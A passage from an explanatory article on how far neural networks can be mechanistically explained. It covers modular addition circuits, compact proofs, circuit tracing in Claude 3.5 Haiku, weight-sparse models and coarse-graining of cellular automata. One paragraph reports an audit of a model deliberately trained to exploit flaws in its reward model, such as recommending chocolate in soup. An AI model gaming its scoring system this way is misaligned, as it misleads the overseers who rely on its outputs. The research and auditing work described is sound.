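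This weakness let researchers tell the two methods apart by looking inside the network, which they could not have done by checking whether its answers were correct. In a Pizza network, unlike in a Clock network, the score of the right answer should depend on how far apart the inputs are. When the researchers isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

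McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more general algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 113 can't be split exactly into smaller problems this way, but a network can do something similar. On the circle for frequency 14, the numbers 21, 29, 37, 45 and 53 lie next to one another, so a unit with that frequency can respond to the whole group. Units with other frequencies respond to different groups, and only the right answer is in every group.

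Whether the two methods count as the same explanation depends on what the explanation is for. The general algorithm is enough to explain why several frequencies are necessary, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza method.

Most of the networks in the Clock and Pizza experiments fitted neither method clearly. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on the validation sums, only 34.31% had clearly circular representations of the numbers. For transformers with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these to later work.

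These shares may make the networks look more varied than they are. To pass the test, a network needed each of the four strongest patterns in its representation of the numbers to consist of nearly a single frequency. A network could fail because some of these patterns mixed two frequencies, even if each hidden unit used only one. McCracken and colleagues examined the hidden units and found that their general algorithm described networks with up to four layers. Even so, the network that Nanda and colleagues explained may have been unusually tidy.

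### Too many explanations

Many different explanations of the same network can pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for all the explanations that would count as correct for a very small network. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first tested every possible part of the network to see whether it could compute XOR on its own, and found 85 circuits that could. They then looked for ways to read the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found 45,543 consistent readings, an average of more than 500 per circuit.

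They also worked in the other direction, starting with two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looking for places in the network where each gate might be. To test a placement, they changed the gates' values and made the corresponding changes to the network's activity. The gates and the network always responded alike in 159 placements, which included some for each way of building XOR. Many of these explanations contradict one another about which gates the network uses or where they are.

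The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce it further. Selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation.

These results are a reason to doubt any claim to have found *the* mechanism of a network, but they do not support the claim that networks have no mechanism. Each of the rival explanations is a short sequence of logic gates. XOR is also an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, too few to rule out many explanations. And a part that computes XOR when the rest of the network is removed is not necessarily the part that the whole network relies on.

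Explanations of modular addition have faced stricter tests. Nanda and colleagues tested the network both with the five frequencies removed and with only those frequencies kept, and Zhong and colleagues chose between two algorithms that made different numerical predictions. These tests narrow the choice but don't prove that no other explanation would fit. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ greatly from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks must show that it does. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

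Comparing explanations requires a definition of when two are the same. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two explanations are equivalent if they fit exactly the same networks. Their test, Congruity, makes variants of two networks by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour in question. It then checks whether each network's internal activity is more similar to its own variant's or to the other network's. The score is 0 if each network is always more similar to its own variant, and 1 if there is no consistent difference.

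They tried the test on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They built six algorithms into the networks, four that sort the list and two that count. Networks with the same algorithm got high scores. The four sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 among themselves, but 0.01 when compared with the counting ones. The test can therefore detect partial similarity, which may suit cases like the Clock and the Pizza better than a plain yes or no. It does not identify the shared algorithm. Making the variants also requires already knowing which parts of a network can be changed safely.

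### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

An explanation that captures how a network works should make it easier to prove that the network performs well. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into what is probably the most direct measurement yet of an explanatory shortcut.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studied 151 one-layer transformers trained to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so a computer can establish the exact accuracy by trying them all. This brute-force proof needs no understanding of the network, but it takes about 140 trillion operations.

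The mechanism is simple. Attention gives more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and the network then copies the number that receives the most attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The researchers used these facts in 102 different strategies for proving that a network's accuracy is at least a certain value. Four of them show the trade-off:

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
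|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also group small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy requires checking only inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other number. Because attention takes a weighted average, a network that is right on all the relevant simplified inputs must also be right on the rest. This leaves roughly 64^3 combinations to check instead of 64^4. The network's structure also allows the computer to reuse intermediate results, and the proof becomes about four million times shorter.

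The third strategy avoids going through all those combinations. Because numbers well below the largest receive little attention, it treats them as a group and assumes that the network does as badly on all of them as on the worst. This makes the proof shorter again, but the guarantee falls by 25 percentage points because the rougher explanation rules out fewer mistakes, even though the network makes no more of them than before.

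The guarantee also depended on how well the explanation fitted a particular network. Part of the explanation is that attention depends only on the size of the number. Among proofs of about the same length, those for networks that came closer to this pattern tended to give better guarantees. A proof can therefore show that an explanation is inaccurate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a general test for explanations of this kind, in which greater accuracy usually requires a longer proof.

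Unstructured noise limited the proofs most. The tables of weights that control attention each contain one strong pattern and small, irregular deviations from it. When the network combines the tables, the deviations mostly stay small. But a proof that doesn't work out the combination in full has to allow for the worst case, in which they all reinforce one another. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but in the worst case they add up to 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified each table separately, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless.

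Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors fail to build up. If so, this part of the network resembles the systems Wolfram describes, which people can run but not summarise. The noise would be incompressible rather than irreducible, however, since a computer can multiply the tables out in a moment. The network also works despite the noise. They suggest that future work might accept estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees.

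Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to settle a disagreement about networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. *A Toy Model of Universality* and a later paper by Stander and colleagues had explained these networks differently. Wu and colleagues found structure that both papers had missed, and turned both earlier explanations and their own into proofs. The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee of accuracy. The proof based on the new one took a third of the time that brute force did, but guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks.

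People had to write all these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them automatically with a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity in many layers as a combination of features. The method gave meaningful guarantees for individual parts of a small language model that writes children's stories, but none for the model as a whole, because the errors were too large. Much of the error arose where several features act on the same unit at once, because the proof assumes that only the strongest one matters.

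### Why did these networks learn a mechanism?

Training can produce an intelligible mechanism, as it does in networks that learn modular addition. This does not contradict Wolfram, who says only that we should not expect one in general. He usually found none in his rule arrays, which differ from the modular addition networks in the task, the search method and the pressure to remove useless parts.

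Finding a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps is a single problem, and any array that produces such a pattern solves it completely. Modular addition, by contrast, consists of 12,769 problems that all follow one rule, so a network trained on 30% of them can solve the rest only by learning at least part of that rule.

A regular task does not guarantee a regular solution, though. In the run that Nanda and colleagues followed, the network spent the first 1,400 rounds memorising its roughly 3,800 training sums and did badly on new ones. The circular algorithm then developed gradually until about round 9,400, but the network still did badly on new sums because the memorised answers interfered. Over the next 4,600 rounds, weight decay removed most of what the network had memorised, and its accuracy on new sums rose sharply, a delayed jump known as *grokking*.

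Both solutions fitted the training sums, but the circular one needed smaller weights, so weight decay favoured it. Without weight decay or some similar restraint, the networks did not switch to the circular solution. Wolfram's procedure had no such restraint.

Gradient descent probably helped too. It can gradually strengthen a pattern spread over hundreds of units, while Wolfram's search changed one position at a time. But none of these experiments trained a rule array on modular addition or a transformer on the 50-step problem, so they cannot show how much each difference mattered.

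The researchers also benefited from knowing exactly what the networks were supposed to compute and from already having the necessary mathematics. Even so, Nanda and colleagues report that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and they expect larger networks to require automated methods. Nobody can write down the rule for continuing English text, so researchers studying a language model do not know in advance what to look for.

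Small networks can also be hard to explain. *AlgZoo*, a collection published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), contains networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, all trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC's researchers more or less fully understand, by their own standard, has 32 weights. They do not think the field is close to fully understanding the rest, and they argue that networks with a few hundred weights will probably have to become easy to explain before anyone can fully explain one with billions.

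## How much of a large language model has been explained?

Nobody has explained a large language model nearly as fully as the network that adds modulo 113. One of the most detailed attempts comes from the AI company Anthropic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for following a model's computation on a single prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimate that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they described only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

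### Features in place of units

A single unit in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things. One likely reason is *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has units. Each concept is then spread across many units, which it shares with many other concepts.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network meant to undo this mixing. It learns to describe the activity at one point in the model as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. Training penalizes it for differences between the sum and the real activity, and for using many features at once. Researchers then label a feature by reading texts on which it is active. The part of the activity that the sum does not reproduce is called the error, or residue.

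Ameisen and colleagues used a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a *cross-layer transcoder*. It learns to produce the output of a layer's units from their input, so it can replace them. Each feature takes its input from the model's activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The largest dictionary for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

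Replacing the original units with the features gives a *replacement model*. Ameisen and colleagues tested how often such a model predicts the same most likely next token as the original, using a smaller research model with 18 layers and a dictionary of 10 million features. The two models agreed on 50% of the prompts. To leave out the easiest predictions, the test used only prompts that the original model had completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. The 50% figure measures agreement on those prompts, not the share of the model that has been explained, and it was not measured on Haiku. The replacement model also keeps the original's attention layers, so even a perfect match would leave attention unexplained.

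### Attribution graphs

To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model by adding an error term at each layer, equal to the difference between the transcoder's output and the true output. They also fix the attention weights at their values from the original model's run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence for the explanation, because the error terms would produce it however inaccurate the transcoder was.

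With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. A feature's contribution is its activity multiplied by the strength of the connection. An *attribution graph* shows these contributions as arrows that lead from the prompt to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the nodes that have little influence on the output. For one prompt that calls for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report how much the smaller graphs still cover:

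| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from parts still in the graph. Input from error terms and deleted nodes counts as unexplained. As with the compact proofs for small networks, a shorter explanation covers less.

People then manually group features that have similar roles. The simplest example in the Anthropic papers is a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". A direct connection from Dallas to Austin also contributes. To test the two-step path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

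*ADAG* (2026) reports that other researchers have found very similar circuitry for this question in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *ADAG* also groups and labels features automatically, which would make it practical to examine many more prompts.

### A rhyme

Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Features for words that rhyme with "it" had activated them. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the rhyme to arise only at the last word, which was possible because a language model produces one token at a time.

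When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a feature for "green" at various points in the text, but this changed the last word only at the line break. The "rabbit" features also influenced earlier words by activating features for comparisons, which promoted the word "like". In a random sample of 25 other poems, the researchers activated the features for either "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended in that word 70% of the time.

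These interventions are good evidence that the features help to determine the line. Someone who reads the features at the line break can make a reasonable guess at the last word before the model has written any of the line. To that extent, reading the model's internal activity is a small shortcut for predicting its output without generating every word in turn.

The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the dictionary may have lacked a feature for the rhyming word, or the model may not have selected a word in advance. A graph with no such feature does not show which of these happened.

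### Two-digit addition

For the prompt "36+59=", the attribution graph splits into parallel paths. One path combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 to give a sum near 92. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to give a sum ending in 5. Together, these results give 95.

The second path contains features that respond specifically when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain why an intermediate step like this is necessary. Suppose a single unit should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not for sums other than 5. Its input is an amount that depends on the first number plus an amount that depends on the second. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 then add up to the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs are both above zero, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the unit also responds to a wrong sum. A model can avoid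 this by first recognising particular pairs of digits, much as people learn a table of one-digit sums.

Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the ones place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91. The explanation is right that last digits and sizes follow largely separate paths, but it does not predict every result.

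The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in texts that are not about arithmetic. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model predicts the year. The first volume was published in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. A single entry in the description can therefore explain part of the model's behaviour in many contexts.

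When the researchers asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph shows nothing like this, so a model's own account of its method cannot replace examining its internal activity.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, had already described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". They found units that each respond to a narrow pattern, such as a number within a certain range, and promote the answers that fit it. No unit solves the whole problem, but together they usually produce the right answer. The Anthropic papers broadly confirm this and show how the heuristics are connected.

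A description made of heuristics is much longer than the descriptions researchers have found for modular addition. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues count 2,931 features that are prominent on the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Many of these may do no arithmetic, since some features only indicate that the prompt is about numbers. But even a few hundred heuristics, each easy to understand, would make a long explanation for such a simple task.

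Some of that length may come from the dictionary, if the transcoder is cutting a few smooth patterns into many separate features. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent numbers with patterns that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, consistent with a version of the Clock method. Splitting these patterns could explain only part of the length, because some important features respond to sums that begin with particular digits, which repeating patterns do not describe well.

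### What the graphs leave out

An error term has arrows leading out of it but none leading in, so nobody can trace its causes. Error terms sometimes hide nearly everything of interest. In one case, Haiku refused a request for malicious software in which most of the words were scrambled. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not find out what had activated the refusal features.

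The graphs also do not explain why the model attends to one position rather than another. They show only what information moves between positions. One prompt was a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with three options. According to the graph, the model answered "B" because a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" was active on the correct answer. The graph does not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, because that depends on attention. Researchers found features that mark correct answers only after further investigation. The graphs also omit features that stay inactive because others suppress them, unless a researcher already suspects that they matter and adds them.

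The features are often narrower than the concepts people want to study. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger dictionaries tended to have even narrower features, so enlarging the dictionary can reduce the error while making the explanation longer and more fragmented.

Finally, the replacement model may reproduce the original's activity by different means. The researchers changed the activity in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The differences grew considerably over more layers. Interventions on the original model are therefore better evidence than the graphs.

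The figure of "about a quarter" is therefore hard to interpret. It measures how often the researchers judged that they had learned something satisfying, not how much of the model's computation they had explained. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of the field, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) conclude that most current research addresses only fragments of the goal of reverse-engineering a network.

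### A simpler description of the same mechanism

Some of the complexity in an attribution graph comes from the method rather than the model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a study of how Haiku continues text with a fixed line width. The model receives only a series of tokens, but it has to predict a line break when the next word will not fit. In one prompt, lines hold up to 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word needs ten. Haiku correctly predicts a line break.

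An attribution graph for this prompt contained features that respond to overlapping ranges of the character count, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. The researchers found ten such features. They also averaged the model's activity for each count from 1 to 150, and found that the 150 averages lie along a winding curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The ten features respond to successive stretches of this curve.

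The curve makes the rest of the mechanism easier to describe. The model represents line width on a similar curve, and an attention head rotates the two so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, because one head would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Later in the model, the space remaining and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

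Interventions support the account. Removing the six dimensions in an early layer had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activity for 42 characters with the average activity for a different count changed whether the model predicted a line break.

Gurnee and colleagues call the extra complexity of a description in separate features a "complexity tax". A geometric description reduces this tax, but finding one takes researchers a lot of time, and the approach works best for quantities that people already know how to measure. Their first attempt, without an attribution graph, made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. The counting also remained complicated, since many attention heads in several layers each contribute part of the curve.

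### Models trained to be readable

Another approach is to make the model easier to explain. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections.

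The researchers then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task when everything outside it was held at its average activity. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

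The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit in an early layer is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit to locate the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string. Deleting only this circuit severely damaged performance.

Researchers found an unexpected error by explaining a second circuit. To close nested lists correctly, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. A long list should dilute this average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. When the researchers tested long lists, the model made this mistake. Ordinary models of similar ability also made it, which suggests that they use a similar method.

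Gao and colleagues also measured the trade-off between power and understandability that Wolfram had claimed. When they made models of a given size sparser, the circuits became smaller but the loss rose. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights had both smaller circuits and lower loss, so there is no fixed limit on how capable a readable model can be, at least at this scale. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

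The small circuits also explain less than they seem to. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three by hand, which took about a day each, and they chose those three because they looked simple. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9 of them. The same weight can have different functions in different tasks.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain individual weights instead of whole circuits. It reports success for a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary ones. This is closer to a description of a whole network, though a full description would also have to explain how the weights work together.

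### Readable features in random networks

Features with clear labels are weaker evidence than they seem that a model has been explained. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the resulting features scored about as well on an automated interpretability test as features from trained models.

Text has a lot of structure, which a network with random weights does not erase. The same word produces similar activity each time it occurs, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word even though the network does nothing useful with the word. A high interpretability score may therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the network has learned.

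The result does not undermine the experiments on rhymes or state capitals. A random network produces gibberish, so no intervention could make it end a line with another suitable word or name a different state's capital. These experiments test what features do, while the automated scores mostly test whether someone can describe when features are active. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing trained networks with random ones, and also measuring how abstract the features are.

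Labels can also be wrong when the feature is real. Ameisen and colleagues checked the features for addition on every possible sum and found many mistakes in the labels they had first assigned from examples of text. For instance, they had thought the "6 plus 9" feature responded to any sum ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be harder to avoid for features related to refusal, where nobody can list all the cases.

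### What does the residue show?

If Wolfram's argument is right, part of the network may remain unexplained because it has no simple mechanism to find. In a single forward pass, the computation would have to be incompressible rather than irreducible. But researchers may also lack adequate tools, or the unexplained part may be a very long list of ordinary facts and rules that they have only begun to write down.

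There is good evidence that limitations of the tools account for some of what remains unexplained. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 0.61 of the influence on the output back to the prompt with their cross-layer transcoder, and 0.37 with a set of separate transcoders for each layer that had the same number of features. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the method. The tools also have a known gap in explaining attention.

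The explanation of arithmetic looks more like a long list of heuristics. Each is easy to state but covers only certain inputs, so the model needs many of them. Much of what a language model can do may be like this, because facts such as the capital of Texas do not follow from any general rule, and even a perfect tool for explaining the model would have to list them one by one.

Joshua Engels and colleagues studied the residue of sparse autoencoders in 2024 and found that neither explanation is enough alone. A simple linear formula could predict about half of the error from the model's activity, so much of the residue is far from random. But larger autoencoders mostly had high error on the same pieces of text as smaller ones, and the part of the error that the formula could not predict seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features than the rest. If the residue were only a list of rarer features,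 a larger autoencoder should have removed more of it. Some of it may have a structure that a sum of separate features describes badly, like the curve for character counts, or it may have no short description at all.

Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by measuring how an explanation's accuracy changes with its length. They would have to test the explanation on new prompts and by intervening on the model, so that it could not succeed just by recording known answers.

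- If the tools are at fault, a new kind of description should make explanations both shorter and more accurate. The geometric account of character counts is a small example.
- If the model contains a long list of ordinary rules, accuracy should rise steadily as the explanation gets longer. Each addition should make sense by itself and cover a few more cases.
- If there is no short description, accuracy should stay low until the explanation is nearly as long as the list of weights, whatever tool researchers use. The unexplained part should also matter, so that removing it makes the model's answers much worse.

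The last pattern would never be proof, because a better tool might still appear, just as someone might still find a shortcut for rule 30. Applying the same tools to networks with known mechanisms built in would be a useful check. If a tool leaves much of those networks unexplained too, then what it leaves unexplained in a language model is weak evidence about the model.

No published measurement of this kind covers a large language model. Gao and colleagues, who work on making networks readable, write that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

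### Full explanation or targeted use

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying for a full explanation. Gao and colleagues hope to train a series of readable models, up to one as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. If the same kinds of circuit recur in models of all sizes, researchers could use this series to learn what to look for in the most capable models. The Alignment Research Center's work on tiny networks is similarly ambitious.

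Others have narrowed their goals. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability, which judges methods by measurable progress on practical problems. By this standard, a partial explanation is good enough if it helps with a specific task, and a simpler method is preferable if it works better. Gao and colleagues also suggest training a sparse model to match an ordinary one only on important behaviour such as deception or refusal.

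Lindsey and colleagues give an example of targeted use. They studied a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. One flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes, and the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. Lindsey's team found features that represent these flaws, and when they suppressed those features, the model recommended vegetables instead. The features were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even on unrelated subjects. An auditor could learn this without explaining the rest of the model.

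An audit that finds nothing is much less informative than one that finds a problem. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss an important part of a model's computation, so a clean result should only slightly reduce the suspicion that a model is dangerous. How much depends on how much of the relevant computation the method covers, which nobody can yet measure reliably.

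## Can broad features be predicted when details cannot?

People can sometimes predict broad features of a system exactly even when they know no shortcut for predicting its details. Two physicists showed this for cellular automata, the systems Wolfram's argument starts from. Researchers have found simple laws for some broad features of neural networks, such as the average error, but not for the features people worry about most, such as whether a model will deceive its users.

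### Coarse-graining an automaton

*Coarse-graining* a system means replacing its detailed description with one that has fewer variables and follows its own rule. Engineers do this when they describe a gas by its pressure and temperature instead of tracking its molecules. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for such descriptions of elementary cellular automata in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) and at greater length in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006).

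They divide the row into blocks of N cells and map each block to a single coarse cell. In N steps, a cell can be affected by at most N cells on either side, so a block's contents after N steps depend only on that block and its two neighbours. The coarse row can therefore follow the same kind of rule as the original, in which each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. One coarse step corresponds to N original steps.

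The map is useful only if it meets one condition. Write F for the original rule, P for the map from blocks to coarse cells, and G for the coarse rule. For every possible row a,

P(F^N(a)) = G(P(a)).

On the left, we run the original automaton for N steps and then map the result. On the right, we map the starting row first and then take a single coarse step. If the two always agree, we can compute the coarse row from P(a) without computing the details.

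Rule 146, one of the two rules in Wolfram's first rule arrays, shows how this works. It turns a cell black if the neighbourhood is 111, 100 or 001, and its patterns generally look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld take blocks of three and make the coarse cell black only if all three cells are black. The coarse rule is then rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black. Here are three steps from a row with nine adjacent black cells:

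```
          Rule 146                 Coarse row
  row 0   ... ### ### ### ...      . # # # .
  row 1   ..# .## ### ##. #..
  row 2   .#. ..# ### #.. .#.
  row 3   #.# .#. ### .#. #.#      . . # . .
```

Under rule 146, three adjacent black cells can come only from five adjacent black cells in the row before. A cell becomes black only if its neighbourhood is 111, 100 or 001. If the first cell's neighbourhood is 001, the second's begins with 01, which always gives white. If the first is 100, the second has to be 001, and then the third begins with 01 and gives white. The first must therefore be 111, which forces the other two to be 111 as well, so all five cells above them are black. By the same reasoning, five black cells need seven in the row before, and seven need nine. A three-cell block is therefore all black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were all black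 at the start.

This makes it possible to predict a block's colour without simulation, because a block is all black after 3,000 steps exactly when the 2,001 blocks centred on it were all black in the first row. But the forecast gives very little information. If coin tosses decide the first row, the chance that all 6,003 of those cells are black is negligible, so the forecast is almost always "not all black". It also leaves out differences that matter to the fine pattern. When Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a detail of the starting row that the map ignores, the effects spread through the fine pattern without limit while the coarse row stayed the same.

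Their coarse-graining of rule 184, a simple model of single-lane traffic, is more informative. Each black cell is a car that moves one place to the right if that place is empty. Counting the cars in each pair of cells gives a coarse cell with a value of 0, 1 or 2, and these values follow a rule of their own. The coarse picture shows empty road, flowing traffic and jams without recording where each car is.

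### How many rules can be coarse-grained?

There are 2^(2^N) − 2 ways to map blocks of N cells to black and white, excluding the two that make everything one colour. The number of maps rises from 14 for blocks of two to 65,534 for blocks of four and more than four billion for blocks of five, so Israeli and Goldenfeld checked every map only up to blocks of four. They also ran a second search, in which they treated two block patterns as the same, merged any other patterns that the condition then forced together, and continued until the condition held or only one pattern was left. This search often produces a coarse automaton with many colours.

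They found at least one coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The other 16 are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and colour-swapped versions. The 2004 paper leaves open whether they failed on these 16 because of limited computing power or something deeper, but by 2006 they suspected limited computing power. Better searches can only raise the count, and others have worked on them, as in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020).

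Rule 30 is among the exceptions, but so is rule 154, which Israeli and Goldenfeld class with the simple rules, whose patterns are periodic or nested. A failed search of this kind is therefore weak evidence that a rule is irreducible. People can also predict some broad features without an exact block map. For example, if coin tosses decide rule 30's first row, about half the cells in any later row will be black.

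The successes need as much scrutiny, especially the one for rule 110. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this rule irreducible because it is universal, although universality alone doesn't prove irreducibility. In the coarse-graining they emphasise, a block of five cells counts as 1 if it reads 01010 and as 0 otherwise. Rule 110 never produces 01010, so after the first coarse step every coarse cell is 0 and stays 0. This lets us predict only that 01010 will not appear, which they admit is trivial. The review *Prediction* (2010) therefore overstates their result when it reports that rule 110 becomes "relatively simple and predictable" from a suitable perspective.

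Their other coarse-grainings of rule 110 have the opposite defect of keeping nearly everything. With blocks of six cells, they could merge only two of the 64 patterns, and with blocks of twelve they could eliminate 1,131 of 4,096. The merged patterns differ only in ways that have no lasting effect, so the coarse automaton can still do everything rule 110 does in the long run and is no easier to predict.

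A better example is a 14-colour automaton, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, that can imitate every other cellular automaton. Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained it, using blocks of two cells, into a four-colour automaton in which no cell ever changes. The coarse row records three kinds of persistent structure and omits everything more complicated. The result depends on how they filled in the rule-table entries that the original design left open, but it shows that a universal system can have a predictable feature that is more than the absence of a pattern.

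Such a system is also easy to build on purpose. If each cell holds a letter and a digit, with the letters following rule 110 and the digits following rule 128, the whole system is at least as hard to predict as rule 110, but the digits alone are easy to predict. So a predictable feature in an irreducible system means little unless it is one that someone wants to know about.

Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that nearly every automaton can be coarse-grained if the blocks are large enough. The table for updating a block of N cells has 2^(3N) entries, but the eight entries of the elementary rule generate all of them, so a large table is full of regularities. With blocks of two, they could coarse-grain about a third of the elementary rules, compared with about one in 16 million four-colour automata chosen at random. They offer experiments rather than a proof, and some of these count trivial cases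 like that of 01010, though a similar trend appeared in a test that allowed only maps with equal numbers of patterns on each side.

They conclude that irreducibility is not a good measure of physical complexity, because a physicist usually wants the broad features and those may be simple. So the lack of a shortcut for the whole system does not show that nothing useful about it can be predicted. But a feature chosen in advance may not be predictable. They say that the system determines which maps are valid, and people can choose only among those.

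### Park's argument from ecology

Peter Park's 2022 essay *The Limited Upside of Interpretability* applies irreducibility to AI safety. Park has a background in biology and social science, and he thinks ecosystems, brains and genomes are the best guide to what large neural networks will be like.

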